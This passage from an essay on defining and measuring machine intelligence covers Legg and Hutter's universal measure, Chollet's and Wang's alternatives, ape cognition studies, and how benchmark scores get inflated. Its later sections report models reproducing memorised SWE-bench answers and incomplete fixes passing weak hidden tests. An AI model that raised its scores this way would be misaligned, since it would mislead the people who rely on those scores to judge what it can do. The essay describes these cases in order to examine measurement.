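If no universal machine is special, one could average over many of them, so that a contrived machine would affect the result only in proportion to its weight. But there are infinitely many universal machines, so the weights can't all be equal, and Müller failed to find a natural way to assign them.

Even with only two machines, the weight given to each can decide whether A or B scores higher. In the three-environment example, weighting the machines equally gives A 0.167 and B 0.147. If the first machine gets 60 per cent of the weight, A falls to 0.148 and B rises to 0.169. B overtakes A when the first machine's weight reaches about 55 per cent.

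An average of two sets of weights is another set of weights, so averaging doesn't solve the original problem. Researchers could more usefully check whether a ranking depends on the choice of machine by repeating a test with twenty plausible machines and reporting how many give A the higher score. If all twenty did, a sceptic would have to produce a plausible machine that gave a different result.

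### Choosing a machine by convention

Metrologists chose the metre by agreement, and nobody thinks that makes length subjective. Researchers could likewise agree on a reference machine, and standard practice in algorithmic information theory already comes close. In *Law without law* (2017), Müller himself picks an arbitrary universal machine and defines everything relative to it.

The comparison with the metre is misleading because switching reference machines can change which of two agents scores higher. Switching from metres to feet never changes which of two ropes is longer, since it multiplies every length by the same number. Decathlon scoring is a closer parallel, because officials use agreed tables to turn times and distances into points. Under the tables in use in 1984, Daley Thompson's winning Olympic total was no better than Jürgen Hingsen's world record. Under the tables adopted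 the following year, the same performances put Thompson ahead, by 8,847 points to 8,832.

Agreeing on a reference machine would have similar advantages for AI to agreeing on a scoring table for the decathlon. Laboratories could compare results, and nobody could change the machine after seeing them. The convention would still favour some abilities over others. Legg and Veness explain that a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly. One resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. If researchers wanted a complicated machine, Legg and Veness think it should resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. But an octopus and a trading program deal with very different parts of the real world, so someone would have to decide which parts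 to include.

The proofs don't show how often simple machines disagree in practice. Legg and Veness tried only one machine and found its sensible ranking somewhat reassuring, because picking that machine would have been lucky if most simple machines gave absurd rankings. Running the same agents on a few dozen simple machines would give much better evidence.

### Claiming only a partial order

The most cautious reply is to drop the single score and call one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Suppose a third agent, C, earns 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0 in the three environments of the example. C beats both A and B under any positive weights, so ranking it first doesn't require choosing a machine. A and B remain unranked because each beats the other in at least one environment.

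The reply works for a short list of environments but fails for the full range Legg and Hutter wanted. If two agents sometimes act differently, there is a situation where they would first do so. Some computable environment leads both agents to that situation, then gives the first agent a reward of 1 forever and the second nothing. Another environment does the reverse. Leike and Hutter use this argument to prove that no agent beats any other across all computable environments. Hutter had shown in 2002 that no agent beats AIXI in this sense, but the same is true of an agent that always presses the same button. Even Legg and Hutter's ranking of simple learners, in which each could do everything the previous one could and more, can't hold in every environment.

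*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares agents in pairs, without using a single score or the reference machine. It counts each environment as a vote for the agent that earns more reward there. An ultrafilter, a mathematical rule that decides which sets of environments count as a majority, then determines the winner. But different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently, and the comparisons are even harder to compute than Legg and Hutter's score.

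A partial order needs an agreed list of environments but no weights. The ability profiles that researchers have drawn up for current AI models can be compared this way, since a model that is ahead on every scale is ahead under any weighting. Similarly, a machine that did at least as well as its builders in every environment on the list would be at least their equal under any weighting. If it did worse in even one, some choice of weights would put the builders ahead.

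## Is intelligence the same as the ability to adapt?

Of the ten definitions that Legg and Hutter started from, four use the word "adapt" and a fifth speaks of adjusting to one's environment. Their formula builds on this idea:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V is the agent's expected reward in environment μ, and K is the environment's complexity. Defining intelligence by this formula requires several assumptions that the word "adapt" doesn't obviously imply. The definition assumes that rewards can stand in for goals, and that doing well in many environments matters more than excelling in a few. It also assumes that only behaviour counts, regardless of how much computation produced it, and that the simple environments, which get most of the weight, resemble the ones worth adapting to.

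### Evolved fit, learning and skill

People use the word "adaptation" for three different things, and an animal or machine can have plenty of one and little of the others. The first is the way natural selection fits a species to its environment. It has fitted garden spiders to catching insects with webs, so a spider can build a good web without learning how. The second is learning by an individual, as when a rat falls ill after eating a new food and avoids that food from then on. The third is skill, which is what learning leaves behind. A typist who no longer looks at the keys has a skill that can last for decades without any further learning.

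Bacteria show that the ability to adapt can be very different from intelligence. Psychologists can check a child's intelligence test against later success at school, but Legg and Hutter point out that there is no such check for animals. They remark that if the criterion were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. A population of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic can become resistant within days. This usually happens because the susceptible bacteria die and the resistant ones multiply, without any bacterium learning anything. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that some researchers claim intelligence for swarms, plants, fungi and bacteria. They describe the dispute as one over whether such behaviour is only the species' evolved adaptation or is the individual's own and not hardwired.

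Equating intelligence with adaptation is plausible only if adaptation means the individual's own learning. The formula doesn't measure that learning separately, because it counts reward from the first round. An agent born with the right habit for an environment therefore scores slightly higher there than one that has to discover it. No single habit suits every environment, but an agent could start with many habits and a cue for each. Its score would then reflect what its designers or ancestors had learned, as well as what it could learn itself.

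### Rewards in place of goals

Legg and Hutter admit that an agent with no goals might be intelligent, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would make no practical difference. Their definition therefore requires goals. Building a goal into each agent would limit it to that goal, while using rewards allows the goal to vary, since a dog that only wants treats can still learn whatever trick earns them.

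Legg and Hutter acknowledge a drawback to this. An agent has to work out what the task is as well as how to do it, and a low score doesn't show which of the two it failed at.

Some goals are also hard to express as rewards. David Abel and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), for rewards that depend only on the current situation. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms, each with a red door and a blue door, and its goal is to use the same colour both times. Let the red and blue doors pay r₁ and b₁ in the first room, and r₂ and b₂ in the second. Both matching routes must pay more than both mixed ones, so adding up the two matching routes must give more than adding up the two mixed ones:

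(r₁ + r₂) + (b₁ + b₂) > (r₁ + b₂) + (b₁ + r₂)

But the two sides are the same sum, so no choice of rewards works. Legg and Hutter's environments avoid this problem because their rewards can depend on what the agent did earlier, so they can reward a match. They can't represent every attitude to risk, though. V is an average, so a certain reward of 0.5 has the same value as a coin toss between 0 and 1, while someone who cares only about the worst possible outcome would prefer the certain 0.5.

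A deeper difficulty is that the environment sets the goal in the formula, whereas in Robert Sternberg's definition people succeed by getting what they themselves want. Legg and Hutter concede that people don't work the way the formula does, because the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person. But an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. Setting rewards from outside is therefore a sensible way to run a test, but making them part of a definition replaces the ability to get what one wants with the ability to get what the tester rewards.

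### Breadth and depth

Not everyone thinks intelligence is mainly breadth. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, defined it as the ability to solve hard problems, and a specialist could meet that definition. *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* (Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid, 2015) leaves open whether a system that is outstanding in a few fields and useless elsewhere is more powerful than one that is average in many. It compares the first to a savant, who has one exceptional skill alongside serious intellectual impairments, and the second to a person of ordinary all-round ability.

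If intelligence is the ability to adapt, it is reasonable to rank breadth above specialized skill, because a specialist does well only while its surroundings stay the same. But this ranking follows from the definition, not from a discovery about minds. Breadth is also a poor guide to how much a system could accomplish. A program that could only design better computer chips would have a low Υ, but it might change the world more than a program that was fairly good at everything.

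### Block's table of answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold a sensible conversation without thinking. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of a given length in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Judged by its behaviour alone, the machine is as intelligent as the person it imitates. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

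Nobody could build Block's machine. Legg and Hutter cite an estimate that each character of English text carries only about one bit of information, because people can predict text so well. If a conversation runs to 1,000 characters and the judge types half of them, the judge has about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, plausible things to say, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But Block needed only a logically possible machine, because a definition is supposed to cover possible cases as well as actual ones.

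Legg and Hutter accept that their definition scores such a table highly. They cap the total reward in each environment, so nearly all the expected reward arrives within some finite number of rounds, and a large enough table could come arbitrarily close to the top score.

One reply to Block is Dowe's proposal that the Turing test also require the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject. A table stores every answer separately, while someone who understands arithmetic can answer endless sums from a few rules. The requirement rules out the table and explains why it seemed stupid. It also gives up the purely behavioural definition, since nobody can judge compression without looking inside the machine.

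Real lookup tables suggest another reason to examine how a system gets its answers. Chess programmers have stored the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces on the board. A program that consults this table plays those endings perfectly, but the table is no help with eight pieces. Someone who watched the program play only those endings might greatly overestimate how well it plays the rest of the game. Legg and Hutter's definition covers all the environments, but every actual test covers only a sample. A tester who knows how a system gets its answers can judge much better whether its success will extend beyond the sample. The system's method can therefore be important evidence in a test even if it is irrelevant to the definition.

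Behaviour can also make someone seem less intelligent than they are. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe Kate Allatt, whom people assumed to be in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Her intelligence stayed the same when the interface changed. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a universal test needs one task, with a different interface for each kind of test-taker. The interface must neither give away part of the solution nor hide information about the task.

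### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

The formula also doesn't account for how much computing an agent does between one action and the next. Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent is already subject to them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent because they used so much computing power.

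This is hard to reconcile with their view that trying every possibility might not take much intelligence. An agent that tries a million possibilities in the world does badly on their measure because it collects little reward meanwhile, but an agent that uses the same brute force to simulate them all before acting loses no reward. AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of the scale, is the extreme case of the second kind, and it can be perfect only because the environment doesn't change while it computes.

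Pei Wang, a computer scientist who builds a reasoning system called NARS, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He says a definition should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains the restriction: the system is finite, must be open to new information at any time and must work in real time. A system that already has all the knowledge and resources its goals require has no need to adapt, so AIXI, which needs unlimited computing, falls outside Wang's definition.

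Wang also judges adaptation differently, by whether a system would reach its goal if the future were consistent with its past experience, rather than by whether it actually does. By this standard, the player who is shot for saying yes in the thirteenth round of Legg and Hutter's banknote game has adapted well. Wang can excuse him in a single game, without averaging over many as Legg and Hutter do. Some reviewers think Wang goes too far. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly because people look for it when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

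Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a system's problem-solving ability at a given moment, S(t), from the rate at which that ability changes, S′(t). S′ is zero for an ordinary calculator. It is positive for a typical machine-learning program during training and then falls to zero, and it stays roughly constant for a system that keeps adapting. Wang calls S skill and thinks S′ is closer to what people mean by intelligence. The two are correlated in humans because everybody starts from a similar point, but a program can have a very high S and an S′ of zero.

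The distinction is useful, but comparing rates of learning requires a more informative scale than comparing skill does. Suppose one system improves from 20 to 40 correct answers out of 100, and another improves from 80 to 90 in the same time. The first gained twice as many correct answers, but it cut its errors by only a quarter, from 80 to 60, while the second halved its errors, from 20 to 10. Which system learned faster depends on what counts as an equal step, so measuring S′ first requires an interval scale for S.

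Wang thinks no single measure can meaningfully compare systems built on very different ideas of intelligence, and that testing a robot with unfamiliar senses on human problems would be pointless. He would compare systems in pairs, treat each of many tests as partial evidence, and base any score only on a system's rank among those compared. The score would change with the population, as an IQ does.

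### Chollet's price for skill

The AI researcher François Chollet shares Wang's view that skill is not intelligence, but proposes a formula for the difference. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Leaving out some detail, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

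The average covers a chosen range of tasks and the different courses of training that lead to the required skill. Value is how much the tester cares about a task. Generalisation difficulty is high when the training leaves much of the solution for the system to work out. Priors are what the system knew about the task before training, and experience is the information about the task it received in training.

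Suppose two systems reach the same skill at sorting faulty parts from good ones, the first after 10 practice cases and the second after 10,000. If neither started with any built-in knowledge, and every case provides the same amount of information, the formula's denominator is 10 for the first system and 10,000 for the second. With everything else equal, the first is 1,000 times as efficient. But if an engineer had built knowledge worth 9,990 cases into the first system before it began practising, its denominator would also be 10,000 and it would have no advantage. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark based on Chollet's ideas, similarly warns that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited priors or training data.

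Chollet counts information relevant to the solution that the system has not yet absorbed, rather than the number of cases. A case that repeats something the system knows therefore adds nothing to the count, while a lesson that a slow learner misses is counted again each time it appears. The exact definitions use algorithmic complexity, which nobody can compute. Priors are an even bigger problem in practice, because nobody can say how many bits of information about faulty parts a child, a chimpanzee or a language model starts with.

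His benchmark, ARC, avoids the calculation by trying to give every test-taker the same starting knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles are meant to need only knowledge that humans have innately or acquire very early, such as what an object is, so ARC compares test-takers with people by design. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits ARC with being hard to solve by adding training data, but warns that it may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence. Wang finds Chollet's definition close to his own, but considers ARC too focused on vision to suit a system like NARS.

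Efficiency can also mean different things, such as learning from few examples or using little energy. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and counts this in favour of Chollet's definition. But the figure comes from comparing performance with cost. A system could learn from very few examples and still use an enormous amount of electricity, and Chollet's formula would not lower its score. Wang's definition covers both kinds of efficiency but does not specify how to weigh one against the other.

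Chollet's measure leaves out too much to show what a machine can do. A surgeon who needed twice as many practice operations as a colleague may now be just as good. But Chollet is right to subtract training when the goal is to predict how a machine will cope with a task nobody prepared it for, because training, like the surgeon's years of practice, makes that harder to judge.

### Changing the environment, or leaving it

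Wang and Chollet both describe a system that adjusts itself to tasks set by others. Sternberg has long objected that intelligent people also adjust their surroundings to suit themselves. Someone with an impossible manager can learn to put up with him, persuade the firm to change how it works, or find another job. Sternberg calls these three responses adapting to, shaping and selecting environments. In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), he counts all three as adaptation in the broad sense.

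Legg and Hutter's framework can represent the first two, because an agent's actions affect what the environment does next. It can also represent the search for another job, as a move within a larger environment that contains both firms. But the agent can't choose which environments count towards its score. Suppose A earns a reward of 1 in half of the environments and nothing in the rest, while B earns 0.6 in all of them. With equal weights, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.6. If both could choose their environment, A would earn 1 and B would still earn 0.6. Much human success is like A's, in that it depends on being in a suitable environment. People survive Arctic winters mostly by heating their houses, and few would do well without heated houses.

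An agent can also choose its environment to avoid every difficulty, so a test that let agents choose freely would reward those that stayed with easy tasks. Some balance between adapting to an environment and choosing one seems right, but a universal measure would have to set that balance in advance, and nothing in the mathematics of computation helps to set it.

In the book, Sternberg goes further and ties intelligence to the common good. He argues that average IQ rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, yet people have dealt badly with problems that threaten everyone, such as climate change. This is a fair complaint about what IQ tests leave out, but as a definition of intelligence it has the odd result that a brilliant swindler counts as unintelligent because he is selfish. If the standard were the species' long-term survival, bacteria would again rank highest.

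Sternberg's criticism applies most to the assumption that the environments given the most weight resemble those that matter. Legg and Hutter defend their range of environments on the grounds that known physics is computable, but an environment can be computable and still have almost no weight. Although the basic laws of physics may fit into a short program, the particular forest in which an animal has to find food, with its seasons, predators and rivals, needs a far longer description.

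Real animals also adapt to some patterns much more readily than to others of the same complexity. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn certain relationships far more easily through smell than through their other senses, so a rat would seem brighter to a tester who used odours than to one who used lights. The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. The formula's least supported assumption is that simpler environments should count for more. Occam's razor gives us a reason to prefer simple explanations of the world we live in, but not to think that doing well in simple worlds is a good sign of doing well in ours.

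### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

A single measure of adaptive ability also depends on there being a single ability to measure. A 2007 study of children and apes by Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues bears on this assumption. One view is that humans have more general intelligence than other apes and should do better at everything. The researchers favoured the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others. If so, young children would be ahead on social tasks first, and would only later use those skills to get ahead on other tasks.

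The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Children that age have begun to speak but have had little teaching. All the participants were given the same 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as following a reward hidden under one of several moving cups, judging which of two quantities was larger, and using a stick to reach something. Six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze, and understanding a pointing gesture.

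| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, correct | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks, correct | about 74% | about 36% | about 33% |

The cultural hypothesis predicts roughly this pattern, which would be hard to explain if the children just had more of one general ability.

Christophe Boesch in 2007, and Frans de Waal and colleagues in 2008, objected that the children dealt with their own species, with a parent nearby, while the apes dealt with another species, often through a barrier. Many of the apes were also orphans, and their upbringing had little in common with the children's. Humans gave the physical tasks too, and the chimpanzees matched the children on those, but an unfamiliar species is presumably a bigger handicap when the task is to read its gestures than when the task is to find a grape. The result on the physical tasks is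 therefore more secure than the size of the gap on the social ones.

The battery may also be too coarse. Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave it to 18 macaques and baboons in 2012, and the monkeys did about as well as the great apes on most of it. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use. Either monkeys are much closer to apes than most researchers had assumed, or the tasks miss some of the differences.

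Average differences between species don't show whether ability is unified within a species. Chimpanzees as a group could have a distinctive profile even if the individuals that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues examined individual differences and found no single general factor in children or chimpanzees. Children's results separated into spatial, physical and social abilities, and chimpanzees' into a spatial ability and a mixture of the other two. In 2014, William Hopkins and colleagues did find a general factor in 99 captive chimpanzees, and estimated that genes accounted for about half of the variation in it. The evidence for a general ability within a species is therefore mixed, and considerably weaker than the evidence that species differ in profile.

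That is a problem for a single score, because the gap between children and chimpanzees depends on how the tasks are weighted. If all 16 tasks count equally, the children average about 70 per cent and the chimpanzees 56. If physical and social tasks each make up half of the total, the gap grows from 14 points to 19. The gap is zero on physical tasks alone and 38 points on social tasks alone.

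## Does a score guide research or distort it?

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe hoped that contests based on a universal test would speed up AI, but nobody appears to have run a large one. Researchers have run many contests based on narrower tests, so there is plenty of evidence about what happens when people try to raise a score.

The main argument for shared tests is that they settle disputes about which method is better. Nobody can tell if every team tries its own method on its own problems. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, where programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed. The network failed on about 15 per cent of the photographs and the runner-up on about 26 per cent. Neural networks had been out of fashion for years, but soon nearly everyone working on image recognition had switched to them. A contest with prize money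 also attracts people who would otherwise work on something else.

### Three versions of ARC

ImageNet rewarded skill at one task. François Chollet built his benchmark, ARC, to reward learning new tasks, so it is closer to what Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had in mind. The ARC Prize Foundation recounts the benchmark's history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The first two rows of the table show contest winners' scores, and the last row shows commercial models' scores.

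| Version | Task | Time a person needs | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | About 30 seconds | About 20% in 2020, 53.5% in 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with rules that combine several steps | About 5 minutes | 24% in 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Play an unfamiliar game without instructions | Usually a few minutes | 0.5% at release, 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026 |

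The program that won the 2020 contest used brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Most entrants used the same approach for the next three years. The 2024 contest offered over $1 million in prizes and drew 1,430 teams. Its best entries used a more interesting method called test-time training, in which a model continues training on the examples in each new puzzle before it answers.

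OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, also did far better on ARC-AGI-1 than earlier language models. The foundation is proud that its benchmark registered their arrival when others did not. This shows that the benchmark measured progress, but it is much weaker evidence that the benchmark guided research. By the foundation's own account, these models grew out of earlier research on getting language models to write out their reasoning, followed by a long project inside OpenAI.

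The 2025 winners, a team from NVIDIA, combined test-time training with large numbers of artificial practice puzzles. This was a reasonable way to win, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes a larger version of the same strategy as a shortcut. A company can repeatedly have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. After millions of puzzles, the model has practised almost everything the test could contain and hardly needs to adapt.

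The foundation believes this happened to both of the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. In one check, it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle written as plain numbers. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code and wasn't in the prompt. The model had therefore almost certainly seen a lot of ARC material, though this doesn't show how much that raised its score.

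ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of the ten had finished. An AI's score on each level is roughly the square of the ratio of human moves to AI moves. If a typical successful person needs 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent.

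The squaring matters because contestants respond to the scoring rule. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that an earlier preview of the games ranked programs by levels completed and used the number of moves only to break ties. A program could make up to 96,000 moves in a game, so mapping the game out patiently was a good strategy. Under the final rule, the same strategy scores almost nothing.

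### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. They differ because of the harness, the software around a model that passes it each screen, collects its moves and determines how much of its earlier work it can still see. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

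| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra did better in the Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

The scores therefore measure a model and its harness together, much as Bennett argued that software has no behaviour apart from whatever runs it. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. The Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the people who took the test could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. With the Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

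Scores from the two harnesses should not be compared with each other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement.

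A harness can also contain much of the solution. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0 with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that a hand-built harness mostly measures its builder's ingenuity, and it planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for two general features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, clearly labelled.

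Moves are also only one measure of efficiency, and cost is another. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they finished.

### How a target stops being a good measure

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, isn't always true. A target goes wrong when people can raise the score without improving what it stands for. Bathroom scales work well for dieters, but less well for boxers, who sweat off several kilos before a weigh-in and drink them back afterwards.

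A company can inflate a score by taking a test many times and keeping the best result. Suppose it has 27 versions of a model, all equally good, and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions also differ in real ability, with the same standard deviation, the winner will score about 28 points above the average version, and about half of that lead will come from ability and the rest from luck.

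On Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 models there before releasing Llama 4. A company could test many versions and publish only the best. To see how much luck affected scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

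LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the error ranges of those two scores overlap, so the difference is only noise. But a company that can discard the lower score still benefits from that noise.

The size of the benefit is disputed. Simulations by Singh and colleagues give two estimates, about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 points for 20. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, calls the simulation's assumptions arbitrary. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks as new users vote. Neither side is neutral, since several members of Singh's team work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Even 11 points could move a model up a few places when four models are within 17 points of each other.

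### When the answers leak

A model can also score well because it has seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from public open-source projects, each with hidden tests that check the model's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all three models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Google's model did this for one problem when given only its identification number.

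OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned. The roughly 82 faulty problems make up 16 per cent of the full set, so a model with no prior knowledge of the answers should have had difficulty scoring much above 84 per cent. The best published score was 80.9 per cent. When scores are this close to the limit, reproducing memorised answers may be the easiest way to raise them, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

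OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a mostly automated review found 200 of the tasks (27.4 per cent) broken, while human engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

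If that estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 70 per cent, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points must have come from broken tasks. This is possible partly because some hidden tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass.

### Tuning to the test

Fresh questions prevent leaks, but developers can still train a model on the kind of question a test contains. Chatbot Arena's users write new prompts every day, and companies with models on the site collect large numbers of them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI have each received about a fifth of all the data. The researchers also trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts like those on the Arena, rose from 23.5 per cent with no Arena data to 49.9 per cent with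 70 per cent Arena data. The researchers saw little benefit on other tasks.

LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts marked by an AI, so the result doesn't show how real users would vote. That is a good reason not to expect the same gain on the live leaderboard, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve at one kind of prompt without becoming much better in general.

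### Tests that measure something else

A developer who avoids all these tricks can still get poor guidance from a test with low construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78 per cent came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent came with any evidence of validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately.

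Some faults in benchmarks are easy to miss. Problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators have numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model that solves them may fail on problems of the same kind with larger numbers.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to test, using results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, two tests of the same ability often ranked the models no more alike than two tests of different abilities. The benchmarks may be badly made, or the abilities may rise together as companies train larger models, which would fit the general factor that other researchers have found. Either way, a laboratory that improves its model's reasoning score can't be sure that it has improved reasoning in particular.

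Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly with each other. One measure from BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Companies often report only this bias result for a new model, so a company could appear to have reduced bias when it had mainly improved the model's reasoning.

### How long a hard test lasts

Even a test that nobody has gamed may not stay useful for long. FrontierMath Tier 4 began as 50 research-level mathematics problems that can take specialists weeks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13 per cent in autumn 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro then reached 31 per cent and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent. In September 2026, about a year after the 13 per cent record, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 98 per cent and called the test saturated.

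The last two of these scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI revised the problems in June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 of the original 50 problems as corrected and 7 as removed, so even a mathematician who made no mistakes would probably have failed part of the original test.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, with their solutions, but two of its models scored no better on those problems than on the rest. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 50 per cent of those it couldn't. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 and 55 per cent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. These results don't cover Astra, but they suggest that the earlier models solved much of the test by getting better at mathematics, not through leakage. A benchmark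 is meant to be solved this way, though that leaves researchers without a target.

The replacement is a set of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra scored 3 per cent with a budget of $300 per problem. An open problem has no solution that could leak, but once someone publishes one, later models can learn it.

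### Would a universal measure escape?

A test built on Legg and Hutter's definition would remove some of these problems. The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, for example, draws its environments at random from a practically endless supply, so there is no list of questions to memorise. Testing many versions of a system and keeping the best would still raise the score, but by less as the number of sampled environments grew. Quadrupling that number halves the random error and the expected gain from luck.

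Tuning to the test would be harder to prevent. Anyone who knows the reference machine can generate unlimited practice environments from the same source as the test, and ARC's first two versions became vulnerable in a similar way. Legg and Hutter's weights would make tuning even easier, because a developer could prepare an agent for the few very simple environments that dominate the score and almost ignore the rest.

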